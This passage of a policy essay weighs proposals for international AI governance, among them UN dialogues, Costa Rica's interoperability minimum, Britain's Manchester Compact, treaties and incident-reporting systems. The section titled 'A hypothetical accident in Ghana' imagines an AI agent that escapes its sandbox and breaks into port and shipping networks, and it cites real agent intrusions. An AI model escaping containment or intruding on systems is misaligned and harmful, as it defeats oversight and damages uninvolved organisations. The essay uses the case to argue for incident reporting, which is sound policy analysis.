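| Shared evidence | The UN Scientific Panel presents its findings at every Dialogue | Access to unpublished tests by companies and safety institutes |
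| Shared reporting | The US–China incident channel | Any duty to tell a third country |
| Standards that start in a club and open to all | Joint tests by the network of safety institutes | A way for outsiders to adopt or change the standards |
| Political mandate | The Dialogue's co-chairs must seek common understandings | Any instruction about limits on frontier models |

Rules against money laundering show how far a club's standards can spread. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. About 40 members write its rules, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The task force can put a country that falls short on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary of it. The method works, but most of the governments that follow the rules had no vote on them.

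The safety baseline that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to develop would also draw on work from small forums, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the promises companies made in Seoul. Another source would be the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, to which nearly every country belongs.

### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

Before the Geneva meeting, one of its co-chairs, Estonia's UN ambassador Rein Tammsaar, complained that there was no place where all the discussions about AI came together. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he hoped Geneva would become a "Dialogue of the dialogues".

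The phrase has since been used in two ways. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, it is the title of a 90-minute closing session. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, uses it for a proposed lasting system in which small coalitions would work on problems such as detecting deepfakes and the UN would help other countries adopt the results. A Partnerships Hub, which the UN launched with the Dialogue, already lists some of these coalitions.

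Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told the closing session that the UN could be "a reference point" for the G7, the G20 and other summits. But the Dialogue can't require those groups to send it anything. Chatham House wants the UN's digital office to run the system, but acknowledges that the system could not bind the United States or China and, if badly run, could add to the fragmentation.

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) propose that, to make such a system work, the Dialogue should choose a few subjects, name people from different regions to lead each one, set a reporting schedule and create a formal route for outside evidence. One of their models is the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments take turns answering questions about their human rights records. In a similar review for AI, each government could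 say which serious incidents it had learned of and whom it had told.

Bąk and colleagues would also set up a permanent group on catastrophic risk that could commission independent technical assessments. This would fill a gap, because the Scientific Panel only reviews existing research.

### Common terms and common evidence

Costa Rica has the most practical proposal for the months before the next Dialogue. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another transcript from Geneva, Bogantes Zamora calls it "minimal viable interoperability". Interoperability here means that countries' rules can work together without being identical. By May 2027, she wants governments to make progress on five things:

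- shared terms
- risk classes that officials can compare across borders
- consistent documents describing AI systems
- incident reports in compatible formats
- tests that work in many languages

Existing laws show why shared terms would help. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. The EU's AI Act also covers serious harm to property. If an AI agent wrecked a warehouse without hurting anyone, the developer might have to report it to the EU but not to California.

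Speakers in Geneva disagreed about how hard it would be to match different rules. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's government, said a comparison of the G7's code with a Southeast Asian framework had found far more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said his company had tried this kind of matching with an AI model and found it difficult. He said an international standard and the EU's law both call for "transparency", but in the standard the word means that a developer can explain its model, while in the law it means that the developer keeps records such as system logs.

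Iida compared general frameworks, while Ahmed looked at the checks a company has to carry out, so they could both be right. Governments could probably agree on a glossary and a short incident form by May. Comparable risk classes would take longer, because officials would have to decide, for example, whether a day without a hospital's computers is as serious as a $10 million theft.

Costa Rica also wants countries to move toward accepting one another's tests and certificates. A small country could then rely on a foreign laboratory, but testing would become a weakest-link good. If 50 countries accepted one another's certificates, a developer could have an unsafe model certified in the most lenient country and sell it in all 50. Countries would therefore have to audit one another's testers before accepting their certificates.

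A few countries could start by supervising trials of new AI products together and publishing what they learn. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose such trials, modeled on a network through which financial regulators test products across borders. More testers would also help, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants in an August discussion generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes.

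In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij of New York University suggests that the Dialogue's new co-chairs let the Scientific Panel's work guide the Dialogue's structure and the consultations before it. The co-chairs' common understandings will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs found that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so the new ones need a defensible way to choose the Dialogue's subjects.

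They could start with the Panel's finding that developers set their own risk thresholds without an outside check, and ask governments whether a developer should have to notify every country its agents harm. The Panel isn't allowed to answer that question, but its evidence would make the subject harder to keep off the agenda.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants to link the Panel to the network of safety institutes as well. The Panel would then depend less on what developers announce about their own models. However, companies often give the institutes access voluntarily, and they might offer less if they expected the results to reach the UN.

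### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to start with the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the group will agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
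2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would give frontier developers duties that are missing from the areas of agreement in Geneva. AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami this month. The Compact would therefore have a laboratory's support, which the UN's efforts lack.

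The G20 also represents more countries than its name suggests. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so 96 of the UN's 193 members are represented directly or through one of the two unions. The other 97 include Malaysia, where Chinese engineers have trained models on rented chips.

Agreement will be difficult. In early September, the G20 fully backed an American framework for light regulation, and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) notes that China and Russia supported it. The framework favors existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). That leaves some room for the Compact, because bodies like AISI already exist and could do the testing. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both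 the United States and China. Without the United States, the Compact would have no power over most of the leading developers.

Burnham's announcement doesn't mention the UN, but Britain could present AISI's standards at the Dialogue in May. The G20 will probably still be negotiating then, so other governments could suggest changes. If Britain waited until the G20 had finished, the other 97 countries could only accept or reject the text.

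### One convention or many overlapping bodies

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves detailed limits to later agreements, called protocols. The ozone treaty grew out of one. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests something close to this for AI: a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate. For example, a country might agree to report accidents without accepting a limit on training.

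The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which covers Europe and North America, is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it. Its first protocol, in 1984, funded shared monitoring, and a protocol on cutting sulfur emissions followed a year later. The United States did not sign the sulfur protocol but remained in the convention.

The main drawback is that this process is slow. Negotiators began work on the ozone convention in 1982, and the first limits took effect in 1989. At that pace, an AI convention begun after the September 2027 review would produce limits in 2034. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute told the closing session in Geneva that AI already changes from quarter to quarter, so even a yearly cycle of governance is a problem. Governments might also take credit for joining a convention without ever agreeing on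 a protocol that restrains anyone.

Political scientists call the alternative a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge. Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy this way in 2011, and Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment applied the idea to AI in 2024. The term also fairly describes existing AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation identified three kinds of effort under way at the UN's September meetings: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China arrangement on incidents, and the UN's own bodies.

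A regime complex needs no founding treaty, so no single government can block it. But governments and companies can choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, warned in Geneva that fragmented rules could lead developers to move to countries with weaker oversight.

| Proposal | Who would carry it forward | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
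| Dialogue of Dialogues | The UN's digital office, in Chatham House's version | Any outside forum |
| Costa Rica's minimum | National regulators and standards bodies | Any country that prefers its own terms |
| New York University's plan | The Dialogue's co-chairs, with evidence from the Panel | Any government that rejects the common understandings |
| Framework convention | Its members and their secretariat | Any state, which could stay out of the convention or a protocol |
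| Regime complex | Countries that belong to several forums | Each forum, case by case |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, with AISI's standards | Any G20 member |

The United States and China could refuse to take part in any of these links, so a link is more useful if it works without them. Accident reporting does this best, because the country that suffers the damage can file a report even if the developer's government does not.

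### A hypothetical accident in Ghana

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes from its sandbox and breaks into the computers of a port in Ghana. Cargo stops moving for four days, but nobody is hurt. The agent also enters a Chinese shipping company's network. After the attack on the port, it breaks into another organization somewhere in the world every two days. This case is invented but resembles the real intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

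At first, the port's engineers see only that someone has broken in through rented servers in several countries. They can't tell whether it was a criminal, a government or a runaway AI agent. Bogantes Zamora suggested in Geneva that agents should carry an identity that others can verify, and that there should be an effective way to revoke their permissions. An escaped agent might hide its identity, but if it didn't, the engineers would know whom to call.

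Once the developer finds out what has happened, several forums could become involved:

| Forum | What it could do today | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | The United States could tell China that the intrusion into the shipping company was an accident | Neither government has to tell Ghana |
| Safety institute | CAISI or AISI could study how the agent escaped | It may depend on the company for evidence, and Ghana is not in the institute network |
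| UN Scientific Panel | It could publish a brief within about two months, as it did after the Hugging Face attack | It can't demand the company's records or recommend a policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Ghana's minister could describe the damage in May 2027 | It can't order anyone to report, repair or pay |

Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so Ghana could ask Britain for help, but Britain would still need evidence from an American company. The company might not have to report the accident under California's law either, because nobody was hurt. Ghana could easily learn the cause from a journalist.

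If the truth about this agent took 60 days to come out, it would have reached 30 more organizations. If Ghana had instead filed a report in a common format, a shared office had sent it to every government, and potential victims had closed the same weakness by the fourth day, the agent would have reached only two more. Most organizations would be slower than that, but even if they took two weeks, it would have reached only seven more.

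Health officials already have a similar system. The World Health Organization can follow up unofficial reports of an outbreak and ask the country concerned for an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI office with that power could ask the US government whether any American developer had lost control of an agent. If the government did not reply, that would be on record.

Such reports could follow an existing format. The Future Society (2026) held private sessions on preparing for serious AI incidents at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, part of a conference series on AI governance. The sessions built on the OECD's work on incident reporting. Even with a report, Ghana would still have to sue in an American court or negotiate with the US government to be compensated for the damage.

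### Leaks, refusals and weak agreements

A secret shared with 193 governments would probably leak. If each government had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a group of ten. A full account of how an AI agent escaped might also help attackers.

The most widely shared version of a report should therefore contain only what potential victims need, such as the signs of an intrusion and how to repair the weakness. Safety institutes could keep the rest. Similarly, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires a country to tell other countries that may be affected what kind of accident happened, when and where, but lets it supply some information in confidence. Deciding whether to issue a warning is still difficult when no repair exists yet, because the warning would alert attackers as well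 as victims.

In an analysis of why cooperation on AI is difficult, Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. An accident report doesn't require that access, although checking a limit on training might. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

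That is a strong reason not to expect the United States to accept limits through the UN, but a weaker reason not to share reports. An accident involving a Chinese model might first appear in Ghana or Australia, and the United States would want to know about it. The United States and China also need other countries to watch data centers where their rivals could train models, and those countries would have more reason to help if they received warnings in return.

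Dilution is harder to avoid because the UN's universal membership, as the Center on International Cooperation concedes, gives it legitimacy but makes agreement more difficult. A partial solution is to let a club write a strong test and let other governments adopt it one at a time, so that the most reluctant government doesn't decide the wording for everyone. Governments outside the club should be able to comment before the test is final, or they will have no more say than most countries do over the rules on money laundering. Even a small group won't necessarily write strong rules, as the G20's light-touch framework shows.

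The UN also duplicates its own work. Officials in Geneva presented a survey that counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involved more than one body. Another website listing initiatives would do little to reduce this duplication. A common incident form would save work only if regulators accepted it in place of their own forms, so governments should agree on this before they adopt one.

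Kerry and colleagues argue in their Brookings Institution paper that a network of small groups can govern AI better than a central body. They are probably right about developing tests. But in the Ghana example, every group in the network could do its job and Ghana's government might still get no warning. A network that is supposed to warn everyone needs at least one member with a contact in every government. The UN could fill that role with a small office that is always staffed, a much smaller undertaking than a world regulator.

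The *Yale Journal of International Affairs* has published another argument for limiting the UN's role, in this case to standards and ethics. This would rule out UN inspections of data centers, which the United States and China would probably refuse anyway. The UN could still help Ghana, because standards can include procedures for investigating accidents. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the country that built the plane can send a representative. If AI had a similar rule, Ghana would lead the investigation and the United States could take part.

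Governments may agree to these measures only after a crisis, which Chatham House thinks a lasting system may require. They adopted the nuclear accident convention in much the same way, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. Costa Rica's glossary and incident form could likewise help governments act quickly after an AI crisis, even if neither the United States nor China wants them by May.
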